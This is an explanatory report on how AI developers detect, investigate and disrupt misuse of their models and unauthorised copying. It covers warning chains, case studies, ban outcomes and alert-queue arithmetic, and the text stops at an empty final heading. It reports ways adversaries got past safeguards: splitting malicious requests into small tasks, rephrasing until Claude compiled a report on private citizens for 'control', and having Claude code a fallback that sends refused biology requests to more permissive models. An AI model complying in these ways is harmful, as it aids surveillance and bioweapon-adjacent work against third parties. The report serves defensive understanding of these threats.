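# How AI developers detect and act on warnings about misuse and model theft

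## What counts as threat intelligence at an AI developer?

Companies that build large AI models employ investigators to find out who is misusing those models, how and why. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Threat Intelligence team. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has an intelligence and investigations team. Its principal investigator, Ben Nimmo, briefed reporters on a call in October 2025, according to Scripps News. The staff come from older fields. For example, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's team, built the trust and safety organisation at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and has worked on threat intelligence at Google, according to the RSA Conference's profile *Jacob Klein*.

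The term "threat intelligence" comes from computer security. The American standards institute NIST defines it, in its glossary entry *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, as information about threats that someone has analysed, interpreted or enriched to give "the necessary context for decision-making processes". A bare list of suspicious internet addresses is only *threat information*, NIST's broader class, which also includes indicators and security alerts. The list becomes intelligence once an investigator has worked out who uses the addresses, for what purpose, and which colleague could stop them. On its page *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic divides its team's work into detecting, investigating, attributing, disrupting, strengthening safeguards and sharing what the team has learned.

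### Misuse, campaigns and copying

A warning at an AI developer can concern a single user, an organised adversary or the model itself. The September 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* covers all three. Its single users include a researcher outside the United States who spent several weeks using Claude on bird-flu experiments. Its organised adversaries include an espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations and that Anthropic linked to the Russian state. An organised group is more likely than a lone user to return after a ban, because it has spare accounts, a budget and a reason to continue.

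In the remaining cases the adversary wants the model, and the developer is the victim. Unauthorised distillation means covertly collecting a model's answers in bulk, against its terms of use, to train another model on them. Model theft means taking the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) or the secrets needed to reproduce them. Signs of distillation appear in customer traffic, which misuse investigators already examine, while signs of weight theft appear in the company's own networks, which its security staff are responsible for. Banning an account can interrupt distillation, but it does not stop someone who already has the weights, because they can run the model without an account.

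Investigators can't always tell misuse from model copying at first sight. One account in Anthropic's report was used to write a grant application for poxvirus research and seemed to belong to a single scientist, but it was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic says such proxy services, which route requests through accounts that hide customers' identities and locations, sometimes save the conversations and sell them to companies training rival models. A single suspicious account can therefore lead an investigator to both misuse and copying. These attributions are Anthropic's own, and in the copying cases it is accusing commercial competitors.

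### From alert to protective measure

In an invented example, someone opens a chatbot account on Monday in the name of a small travel agency. On Tuesday the user asks the chatbot for a web page that looks like a hotel chain's staff login and stores whatever visitors type into it. A classifier, a program that sorts text into acceptable and suspect, flags the request. That flag is an alert. No person has assessed it yet, and it could easily be wrong, because firms that teach hotel staff to spot fraud also build pages like this.

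On Wednesday a reviewer reads the conversation, finds no sign of a training exercise and hands it to an investigator. The investigator finds nineteen more accounts that pay with the same card. One account contains a planning document that names four hotel chains and the Easter weekend. On Friday she writes to the head of enforcement that an organised group is preparing to steal passwords from staff at the four chains, probably before Easter.

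Her message is a warning, meaning an assessed judgement that harm is under way or likely, passed to someone able to act. Cynthia Grabo, who worked on warning intelligence for the US government for some twenty-five years, held in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) that a warning does not exist until the policymaker has received it and knows that it is a warning. If the investigator had saved her note in a case file that nobody opened, it would not have been a warning, even though she was right.

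Next the company bans all twenty accounts, tells the four hotel chains and adjusts its classifier to catch similar pages. These are protective measures, steps that reduce the harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes two much smaller ones: adding instructions mid-conversation to steer the model's reply, and stopping the reply altogether. More drastic measures include reporting a user to the police or delaying the release of a model.

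### The chain a warning must survive

Military analysts have long described this process as a chain of steps. Regan Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, describes a version by the defence scholar Thomas Mahnken. An intelligence service either collects or misses evidence of an enemy's action. Analysts then interpret the evidence, correctly or not. Decision-makers hear the interpretation and choose whether to act, and if they do, they may take the right step or the wrong one. An AI developer needs to divide the process into more steps, because it sorts an enormous volume of traffic and a banned adversary can soon return under a new name.

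| Step | Who usually does it | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Collection: record and flag activity | Automated classifiers; security staff for the company's own networks | Nobody expected this kind of abuse, or the company kept no record |
| Triage: sort the alerts by urgency | Reviewers | A true alert looks like the false ones around it |
| Assessment: work out who, what and why | Investigators, with specialists on hard cases | The investigator sees one account and misses nineteen |
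| Escalation: pass the case to someone with more authority | Reviewers, investigators, team heads | The message is vague, or the rule for passing it up is too strict |
| Decision: choose a measure | Enforcement heads for bans; lawyers and executives for riskier steps; the board for the gravest | The decision-maker doubts the warning or balks at the price |
| Measure: carry it out | Enforcement staff, engineers, security staff | The ban covers too few accounts |
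| Check: see whether the harm has stopped | Investigators | Nobody looks |

The lower half of this ladder is fairly well documented. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the automated tools (classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, and matching of files against known harmful ones) and describes trained reviewers who read flagged conversations in context. The reviewers can dismiss a case, find a violation or escalate it. A "limited subset" of cases gets a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI's earlier *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small team of reviewers who can ban accounts themselves.

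Less is public about the role of more senior people. OpenAI says that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, but it doesn't say who approves the notification, and it mentions no lawyer, executive or director. The table's entries for those people are therefore inferred from how companies ordinarily work. Reporting a user to the police discloses private conversations, which raises a legal question. Delaying a product costs revenue, and an investigator has no authority to make that decision.

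Collection can miss threats that nobody anticipated. Grabo distinguished an indicator, a step one expects an enemy to take and therefore watches for, from an indication, evidence that the step is happening. A classifier works much like a list of indicators, because it finds what its designers thought to look for. Anthropic's biological classifier largely did not impede two research projects on toxins. Anthropic says this was by design, since the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic also uses software to summarize individual interactions, then looks across a whole account for patterns that single messages do not reveal. These methods help little when a customer has zero data retention, a contract under which the developer keeps no prompts or answers to review later.

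A true case is lost if any one of the seven steps fails. If each step succeeded 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a true case would get through all seven only 48 per cent of the time. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate, because real steps are not independent. A glaring case will probably do well at every step, and a tired team will do badly at several. Still, an excellent investigator cannot make up for a classifier that missed the case or an executive who didn't respond to it.

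The check at the end has no counterpart in Mahnken's chain, and AI developers badly need it. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists covert access to its models, and the operator returned within days. Anthropic writes in the same report that it "disrupted" the activity in each case. The word evidently includes bans that didn't last, so when a developer reports a disruption, the activity may not have stopped.

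### What makes a warning accurate

Suppose the group behind the travel agency attacks the hotels in May instead of at Easter. The investigator was right about the actor, the method and the targets, but wrong about the date. Her mistake matters less if the hotels responded to her message with new login rules, which would protect them in either month, than if they only added help desk staff for one weekend.

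Pearl Harbor is a famous case of a partly right warning. Copple recounts that American naval intelligence had judged since October 1941 that Japan was preparing for war and would probably strike in early December, and that the Navy issued a formal war warning on 27 November. Its analysts in Hawaii were right about the attacker and very nearly right about the date, but they expected Japan to attack Malaya.

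A warning can also be right when nothing happens. An investigator who puts the chance of an attack at one in five is well calibrated if about twenty of every hundred such warnings come true, so no single outcome can show whether she is. Grabo described a warning as a hypothesis that nobody can confirm or refute until it is too late. She also distinguished likelihood from imminence, because an analyst may be confident that an attack is coming long before anyone can say when. A warning can even prevent the attack it predicts. If the hotels reset their passwords and the thieves give up, the warning will look like a false alarm to anyone who judges by results.

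Jack Davis's *Strategic Warning* (2003), written for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, argued that warning should aim to limit damage rather than to predict accurately. A warning that makes only limited claims may serve that aim. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the company banned a group of accounts that likely originated in China, even though it could not establish which institution the operators worked for.

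Davis also separated two levels of warning. Tactical warning concerns a specific incident: who will strike, what, when and how. Strategic warning is notice that a kind of danger has grown, well before there are signs of any particular attack, so that officials can decide what to prepare for. The investigator's Friday message is a tactical warning, while "Criminals will use chatbots to imitate hotel login pages" is a strategic one. (Grabo strictly reserved "tactical" for the moment when attacking forces are already moving, a definition that fits a software company less well.) Davis compared strategic warning to the position of a homeowner who cannot know which night the burglar will come but can buy locks, lights and an alarm. Tactical warning depends on strategic warning, because nobody funds the classifier that produces tactical warnings until a strategic warning has shown the need for it.

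### No action, late action and too little

People who work on preventing wars call it a "warning-response gap" when a good warning achieves nothing. The NYU Center on International Cooperation uses the term in *Warning without response* and observes that even robust early-warning systems rarely lead to timely political action. Wulf and Debiel (2010), in *Systemic Disconnects*, had already asked why regional organisations make so little use of their early-warning systems. At an AI developer, the gap is the failure of a correct warning to produce a timely and adequate protective measure.

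The travel agency could fail to act properly on a warning in several ways. The head of enforcement might never answer the investigator, so that nothing is done. He might ban the twenty accounts too late, a week after the passwords have gone. Or he might promptly ban the one account that the classifier flagged but leave the other nineteen, which is inadequate. This last failure is the hardest to see from outside, because the company can truthfully say that it acted. Ignoring a wrong warning is not a failure, so anyone who alleges a failure must first show that the warning was sound given what people knew at the time.

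Officials can believe a warning and still do too little about it. Davis wrote that, on the public record, intelligence agencies gave strategic warning of a major attack inside the United States before 11 September 2001, and that officials received and believed the warning but did not take measures on a matching scale.

### Reading the adversary's papers, and selling him the service

An AI developer may receive an adversary's internal documents because the adversary uploads them, while an intelligence agency would need a spy or an intercept to get them. The operators in OpenAI's June 2026 report asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, and gave it a document on their strategy for influencing opinion and for building social media accounts that evade detection. A few months earlier, a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement had asked for edits to status reports on covert operations at home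 and abroad, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Anthropic claims that developers see threats in real-world use that even governments cannot, and although it has an interest in saying so, documents like these make the claim believable.

An AI developer can see closely how its own models are used, but little beyond that. OpenAI points out in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that an adversary may use different models at different stages of an operation, so each developer may see only part of it. Even that part can look innocent. When Anthropic investigated a network of dating apps whose "people" were mostly Claude, it found that neither the deception nor the money-making was visible in any single exchange.

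The other oddity is that the adversary is also a customer, so a developer may be collecting a subscription from the person it is investigating. Its precautions also affect its other customers. A stricter threshold for the travel agency would interrupt more work at real travel agencies, some of which would move to a competitor. Anthropic says that its classifiers must process trillions of tokens (fragments of text) while limiting both computing cost and enforcement against harmless content.

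That interest is stronger for some warnings than for others. When someone copies a model, the developer itself stands to lose, and the same actions protect both its customers' money and the company. The developer has less at stake when hotel clerks' passwords are at risk, because the clerks are not its customers.

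## How do developers find and disrupt misuse of their models?

An investigation starts with a lead, which Anthropic says can come from its detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners or open sources such as news reports. The steps that follow, from investigation to stronger safeguards, overlap in practice. Investigators may ban accounts before they know who owns them, and a banned user who comes back can provide the next lead.

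### Where leads come from

Besides using classifiers to examine what a user writes, developers can check account metadata, such as the user's email address, payment card and where they connect from. In the bird-flu case that Anthropic reported in September 2026, the researcher signed up through a privacy-focused email provider with an auto-generated username and connected through rented servers in the United States. Many harmless people do each of these things, so metadata rarely proves misuse by itself.

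Developers can also ban users for being in an unsupported region, which is much easier to show than what a scientist intends. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the two toxin researchers for using Claude from a region the company doesn't serve, after its classifier had let them through. Enforcement staff routinely handle such violations and can pass a suspicious case to the investigators.

Outsiders found some operations first. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped off Anthropic about a user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. The user was producing pro-Russian material that a local radio station broadcast daily. A tip from OpenAI about a Kenyan network led Anthropic to an account used to write fake grassroots tweets in batches of 50. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), public reporting also led the company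 to many accounts that North Korean IT workers used to get and keep remote jobs by fraud, and private partners helped it find more.

Investigators can also search for misuse without a tip. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm. This kind of search can find activity that no classifier was built to flag, but it requires investigators to review a lot of harmless research.

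Unlike Anthropic, Google owns a business, Mandiant, that companies call in after a break-in. Google can therefore learn of an attack from the victim, whichever model the attacker used. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's work and on Gemini, Google's own model. That month Google announced that it had found an attacker with a "zero-day exploit", a way of attacking through a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google believes that the attacker developed the exploit with AI, and says that finding it "may have prevented" a planned wide-scale attack.

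Microsoft also investigates attacks directly. In July 2026, its threat intelligence team published a report on CaptiveCrunch, its name for a method of stealing hotel guests' data over the hotel's WiFi and infecting their devices. Anthropic says the Russian-linked espionage group it banned used this method, so Microsoft's report gives some outside support to the technical part of Anthropic's account.

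Like Anthropic, OpenAI mostly starts with its own users and traces their activity beyond its own products. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that attackers typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), for example, describes a network that ran "pig butchering" scams, in which the scammer befriends a victim before asking for money. OpenAI's investigators found one of the network's golf-themed messages under a stranger's Facebook post.

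The companies' measures are more alike than their sources are. Google says it uses classifiers, builds protections into the model and closes malicious accounts. In February, Google (2026) also said it had strengthened its security controls and Gemini itself after the abuse it saw.

### How investigators join accounts into one actor

Real groups rarely pay for twenty accounts with one card, the way the thieves behind the invented travel agency did, so investigators look for other things the accounts share. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake news sites that looked like independent local newsrooms. Its staff had registered the domains within ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted all the sites behind a single deployment, which let Anthropic tie them to one Claude account. The timing of the articles also showed that the sites were connected. On 11 September 2025, they published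 almost identical stories about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

Developers can also link accounts by their users' work habits. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, using a program that always asked for 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions. A new account that makes the same request is easy to recognise. Some users reveal who they are. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers and disguised connections to hide their identities, but told Claude their employers, jobs and locations.

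It is easier to tell that several accounts belong to the same actor than to identify that actor. In a Chinese operation that monitored public opinion, Anthropic had high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that this actor was a contractor working for government clients. In another case, Anthropic judged with low confidence that an operator who tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. Investigators used to treat skilled work as a sign of government backing, but Anthropic says skill is no longer a reliable signal because a lone hacktivist with Claude can now run a campaign that once took a team.

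Linking accounts can also draw harmless work into an investigation. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small Russian group that was building software for attack drones, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. The opposite mistake is to assume that one person is using an account when a reseller is relaying many customers' requests through it, as in the poxvirus case.

### The chikungunya grant application

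In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus's ability to spread and escape the immune system. Gain-of-function research alters an organism's genes to give it new or stronger properties. Mosquitoes spread chikungunya, which can cause severe pain and fever for weeks or months, and no licensed drug treats it. Such work can help vaccine developers, but it can also make the virus more dangerous.

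The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request. Anthropic still investigated because the application seemed to come from civilian researchers but placed the work at a military research institute.

The request led the investigators to the covert-access platform for life scientists. The platform served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Many were virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. The platform disguised the origin of their requests and used a service with zero data retention to hide the contents.

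A hospital or law firm may want zero data retention as a guarantee that nobody at an AI company can later read its files. A classifier can in principle still screen each request as it comes in, but investigators can't compare it with earlier requests to find patterns such as the Bangladeshi user's fixed batches.

In this case, the platform's own developers exposed it by programming with Claude through grey-market resellers and fake accounts, outside the zero-data-retention channel. In that work, they described academic researchers as customers sensitive to Claude's refusals and built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic would have had much less evidence if the developers had also kept their own work inside the protected channel.

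When the investigation ended in May, Anthropic banned all the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. It also informed the other affected AI companies and government authorities. Every step had worked up to this point. The classifier caught the request, a person saw that it needed a closer look, the investigators found the organisation behind it, and the company acted within the month.

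The operator regained access within days of the ban, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists who used the platform never lost access, because they reached Claude through partner companies that offer zero data retention, and banning the operator's accounts couldn't block that route.

When Anthropic looked again later, it found that the operator was now routing biology questions to more permissive models. The operator had used Claude to write much of the code for this, presenting the task as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research had also advanced beyond a funding proposal. Claude had helped edit its written results, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains. So the classifier that had stopped the grant application did not stop the later editing. In September,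 Anthropic wrote that it was still banning accounts from this cluster as it detected them.

Anthropic's response was quick but inadequate. The company concludes that safe access to its most capable biology models will require checking who customers are and where they work, and retaining enough data to spot misuse. Honest scientists would then have to prove their credentials and give up some confidentiality. Anthropic's evidence does support the conclusion, since a classifier alone could not judge the institute or the platform behind the request.

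### The espionage campaign of 2025

GTG-1002 (short for "Generative Threat Group 1002") is Anthropic's label for a group that used Claude to break into other organisations' networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations as appropriate. The group had targeted roughly 30 entities, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic announced the case on 13 November 2025, about two months after detection.

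The ten days began when Anthropic noticed the group, which was after the attacks had started, so some victims had presumably already lost data. Anthropic chose to ban accounts as it found them. This approach warns a group while its other accounts still work, but waiting until the full operation is understood gives the group more days inside its victims' networks.

Critics fairly objected that outsiders could not check Anthropic's account. The main evidence is a set of conversations on the company's own servers, and only Anthropic has seen all the evidence behind its claim that the group was Chinese state-sponsored. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack methods, lists the case as the *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* and uses the weaker phrase "likely China nexus". MITRE catalogues what others report, so its entry is not an independent investigation.

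In September 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders more information they could check. For the dating-app network, it published domain names, network addresses and app package names, which other investigators can look up in their own records. These details can confirm that an operation existed, but they can't establish how much Claude contributed to it. News coverage doesn't settle that either. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* relies on Anthropic's account and offers no separate evidence for the cases.

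### Three weeks on a stolen key

Some attackers use stolen API keys instead of their own accounts. An API key is a long password that lets a company's software call a model and charges the use to that company. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys from several organisations they had broken into. They used one of these keys for roughly three weeks, during which they compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued to attack a non-profit they had already breached.

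Three weeks passed before the key stopped working, which is a very long time for these attackers. In another intrusion, they went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

The usual methods of investigation fail when an attacker uses a stolen key, because the name, payment details and history on the account belong to a real customer, and the attacker's requests are mixed in with that customer's own. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties entirely on stolen keys, rotating among them so that the traffic blended with the owners'. Shutting off the key, the obvious response, also stops the honest customer's software.

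Anthropic doesn't say when its tools first flagged the ShinyHunters traffic, or who shut off the key. Anthropic may therefore have been slow to detect the misuse or slow to decide what to do about it, or the customer who had lost the key may have been slow to act. Anthropic would be responsible for only the first two, and only an unanswered warning would count as a warning-response gap.

### What "disrupted" covers

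In the weapons chapter of its September 2026 report, Anthropic says "disrupted" means that it banned every account it could link to the actor, "which shut down the whole operation". Some of the cases don't support the claim that the bans ended the whole operation. The table shows how far eight operations had got before Anthropic banned the accounts. The extortion case comes from Anthropic's August 2025 report and the others from the September 2026 report.

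| Operation | Stage | Harm or work before the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling of social media users in Iran and the Gulf | Pilot | Sorting of users by location and politics; no evidence of later stages against real targets |
| Fake news sites of a French advertising agency | Publishing | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, most with little visible readership |
| Dating apps with AI personas | Full operation | Conversations with at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
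| Data extortion (2025) | Full operation | At least 17 organisations potentially affected in a month |
| Hacktivist against European parties | Data stolen and partly published | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets; about 140,000 records, including political opinions |
| Russian-linked espionage | Data stolen | Mail from at least eight organisations; more than 300,000 national identity records |
| Guided weapons in Yemen | Field test | One rocket fired, apparently without success; a simulation toolkit that works offline |
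| Phone surveillance in Mali | In use by the state | A platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards and runs without Claude |

Anthropic tends to catch propaganda early. People who run influence operations use Claude to plan a campaign and write its material before they have an audience, so Anthropic can ban them before many people have read anything. It loses this advantage when the user already has access to a broadcaster. The material from Bangui went out on FM radio, and an employee of a Russian state outlet used Claude to write captions and scripts for live television.

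Timing is a much bigger problem with data theft, because the thieves can finish within hours and a ban doesn't return the records. The hacktivist loaded stolen data into a search engine on the dark web, where anyone could look up by name people linked to the targeted political movement. Anthropic could stop this person from using Claude, but the data was already beyond its control.

Bans are least effective against people who use Claude to build tools that run without it. A consultant in Mali, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a system that intercepts calls and messages on all three national mobile networks and writes reports on any phone number. The system runs on local computers with a local model, and Anthropic says its ban interrupted the consultant's design work "but not the deployment of the platform". The weapons builders in Yemen also kept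 their offline toolkit.

Anthropic plausibly took action in every published case, and it has been candid about several unflattering results. But in many of the published cases, "disrupted" means that a user lost access to Claude, sometimes briefly, after much of the harm had happened.

OpenAI says it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. In its October 2025 report, it acknowledges that a likely Russian influence operation had come back after earlier action. The total doesn't show how many other networks returned unnoticed or how many OpenAI never found. Anthropic says the cases it reports are the most notable and novel it has identified, not typical misuse.

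### What developers change afterwards

After a ban, the developer tries to make the next attempt harder. This often comes too late for the victims of the misuse that led to the ban. For example, Anthropic began developing a classifier for AI-run extortion only after it had found a criminal who may have affected 17 organisations in a month.

Automatic safeguards can limit harm before anyone has time to investigate. The bird-flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models. The researcher had to use Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belongs to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic estimates that the two models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. In the poxvirus case, no classifier intervened, and a customer used Anthropic's much stronger Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application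 in about an hour.

These safeguards work unevenly. Claude refused nine of ten directly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards were less consistent when the developer divided the work into smaller tasks. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to produce a report on potential troublemakers, then complied after the user rephrased the request and named ten private citizens to be put under "control". Anthropic says it is using these failures to improve its safeguards and train its models.

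### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's staff also study users they have already banned to see which users deserve the most attention. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose this subset of the accounts banned that year because they had enough detail about what each user had done.

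For each account, they summarized the activity and matched it to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack methods. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They then gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible impact. They added the three parts instead of multiplying them so that one missing part would not reduce the score to zero. Someone who builds working malware but has no known victim, for example, still gets a high score. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is and doesn't estimate how likely an attack is to succeed.

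Most of the 832 users were preparing attacks. Of these users, 560 used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it for "lateral movement", or spreading from one computer to others inside a network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. Technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of the score, with a correlation of only 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100 although it used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users. It stood out because its operators had Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence with little human help. Anthropic has since adjusted its detection to look for this kind of automation.

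The share of the users who scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months to 56.1 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are doing riskier things with AI, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

Better detection could explain the whole increase. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers are active in each half of the year, and that the company catches 20 per cent of the low-risk ones each time. If it catches 10 per cent of the higher-risk attackers in the first half and 25 per cent in the second, their share of the banned accounts rises from 33 to 56 per cent, even though the attackers haven't changed. Anthropic's other cases suggest that some of the increase is real, but the sample isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

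The study by Guru and colleagues can't support the claim that the number of attackers is growing either, because the researchers chose accounts they had detailed information about and did not count all attackers. Users who hid behind zero data retention or a stolen key are likely to be missing or underrepresented, since investigators would have had less information about them. Some of these users may be the most capable attackers. The researchers also measured what each user did but not how long each continued before Anthropic banned them, so the study can't show whether Anthropic is getting faster at stopping the people it catches.

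## Why do correct alerts wait or go unread?

How quickly a developer stops a dangerous user depends partly on how soon someone reads the alert about that user. A correct alert can go unread for a long time because at first it looks like the thousands of wrong ones around it. Much of the problem comes from the number of wrong alerts, so even a company with capable and well-meaning staff would have it.

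### Rare cases among a billion users

Suppose that a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and that 120 of them are planning violence. (All figures in this example are invented.) A classifier screens every conversation and flags 90 per cent of the planners and one in 10,000 of the other users. In one week it catches 108 of the 120 planners, but it also flags about 120,000 people who are not planning violence, many of them novelists or teenagers quoting films.

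The classifier's *sensitivity*, the share of real cases it flags, is 90 per cent here. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless users it flags, is 0.01 per cent. Its *precision*, the share of its alerts that are real cases, is 108 out of 120,108, or about 0.09 per cent, so a reviewer would open roughly 1,100 alerts for every planner found.

People easily mistake the false-positive rate for the share of alerts that are wrong. In this example the false-positive rate is 0.01 per cent, while 99.91 per cent of the alerts are wrong. The difference comes from the base rate, meaning how common real cases are in the whole population, which here is one in ten million. The formula is:

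precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

In the example, the real cases contribute 0.00000009 and the false ones about 0.0001, more than a thousand times as much. Raising the sensitivity to 100 per cent would therefore barely change the precision. For half the alerts to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 11 million harmless users.

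Computer security researchers have long known that even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Stefan Axelsson (2000) considered a network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from attacks. He calculated that even a detector that caught every attack would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Planned violence among chatbot users is presumably far rarer than attacks in his example.

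At five minutes per alert, reading the 120,108 alerts would take about 10,000 hours a week, or 250 people working full time. A company with 1.2 billion users could probably afford to hire them. But it also has to watch for many kinds of misuse besides violence, and while a reviewer can dismiss an obvious joke in five minutes, judging an ambiguous threat takes longer.

The queue's length doesn't reflect the other 12 planners, who never enter it, or any kind of harm the developer isn't looking for. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, influence operations and child abuse material before the company began searching for signs of self-harm or distress, according to a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, which the Khaleej Times carried as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

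### What a second screening stage changes

A company can put a second, slower classifier between the first one and the reviewers. If the second classifier keeps 90 per cent of the true alerts and 1 per cent of the false ones, about 97 planners and 1,200 harmless users remain. Precision rises to about 7.5 per cent, and the review takes 108 hours a week, which three people could manage.

| Invented set-up | Planners flagged | Harmless users flagged | Precision | Review hours a week |
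|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 108 | 120,000 | 0.09% | 10,000 |
| Same, with perfect sensitivity | 120 | 120,000 | 0.10% | 10,000 |
| Same, with a tenth of the false-positive rate | 108 | 12,000 | 0.9% | 1,000 |
| Two stages; the second passes 1% of false alerts | 97 | 1,200 | 7.5% | 108 |
| Two stages; the second passes 10% of false alerts | 97 | 12,000 | 0.8% | 1,000 |

With the second stage, the system misses 23 planners instead of 12. The benefit also depends on whether the second stage uses different evidence. If both classifiers read the same message, the murder scene that fooled the first may well fool the second, and the result will be closer to the last row of the table. A second stage can do better by examining something new, such as the rest of the user's account, but this isn't possible under zero data retention.

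### When alerts arrive faster than people can read them

If more alerts arrive each week than the reviewers can read, the backlog grows by the difference every week. Suppose the company in the example has no second stage and its staff can read 80,000 of the 120,000 alerts that arrive each week. After half a year, more than a million alerts are unread. If the reviewers read the oldest alerts first, a new alert will then wait 13 weeks.

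Hiring more people may not clear the backlog quickly. If the company now hires enough people to read all 120,000 alerts that arrive each week, the backlog stops growing but doesn't shrink, and a new alert still waits almost nine weeks. If it hires enough to read 140,000 a week, it still needs a year to clear the backlog that built up over six months.

Alerts also wait before a team reaches its limit, because they don't arrive evenly. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer, random arrivals and reviews that last five minutes on average, an alert waits about 20 minutes if the reviewer is busy 80 per cent of the time and about 95 minutes if the reviewer is busy 95 per cent of the time. Waits are shorter when a large team shares one queue, but a shocking news story or a small change to the classifier can still double the arrivals overnight.

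A smaller developer may have few enough flags to read them all. Runway, which makes video-generation models, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it manually reviews all flagged content. In 2025 it submitted 516 reports of child sexual abuse material, or about ten confirmed cases a week, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. Its reviewers must have read more flags than they reported, but probably not hundreds of thousands.

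The best-known claim that a large developer has fallen far behind comes from a former OpenAI investigator, who described a months-long backlog in an investigation published in autumn 2026 by the Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, and its owner Tortoise. In one case, according to this account, a teenager had named a date for an attack, and staff did not open the file until that date had passed.

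This allegation comes from one former employee, and the size of the team that handled the cases is uncertain. If the team was tiny, a modest flow of alerts would have overwhelmed it, and a few more hires might have prevented the delay. If it was large, the fault more likely lay in the classifiers or in how the company ordered the queue. The alleged delay is arithmetically plausible, since a team that can read two-thirds of its alerts will fall three months behind within half a year.

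The teenager's case is also hard to interpret as evidence about warnings. A boy who names a date may be boasting, so the alert wasn't necessarily correct. Executives had no warning to ignore until someone opened the file, and the failure the former investigator describes came earlier, at triage. In the Tumbler Ridge case, by contrast, employees had read the account's posts and about a dozen discussed them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*.

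A company can also shorten its queue by requiring more evidence before it raises an alert. Reviewers then see fewer false alarms, but the company misses more real cases. ChatGPT's notifications to parents may be an example of this trade-off. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'* describes a test by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families. Its researchers spent up to an hour discussing suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on new accounts linked to parents, and none of these conversations triggered a notification. The researchers eventually got notifications on older accounts with weeks of relevant conversation.

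The system may be waiting for a pattern before it alerts a parent. That would spare many families a false alarm, but it would fail a teenager who opens an account in the middle of a crisis. The test doesn't establish this as the cause, and a fault in linking new accounts to parents could produce the same result.

### Why sorting the queue only partly helps

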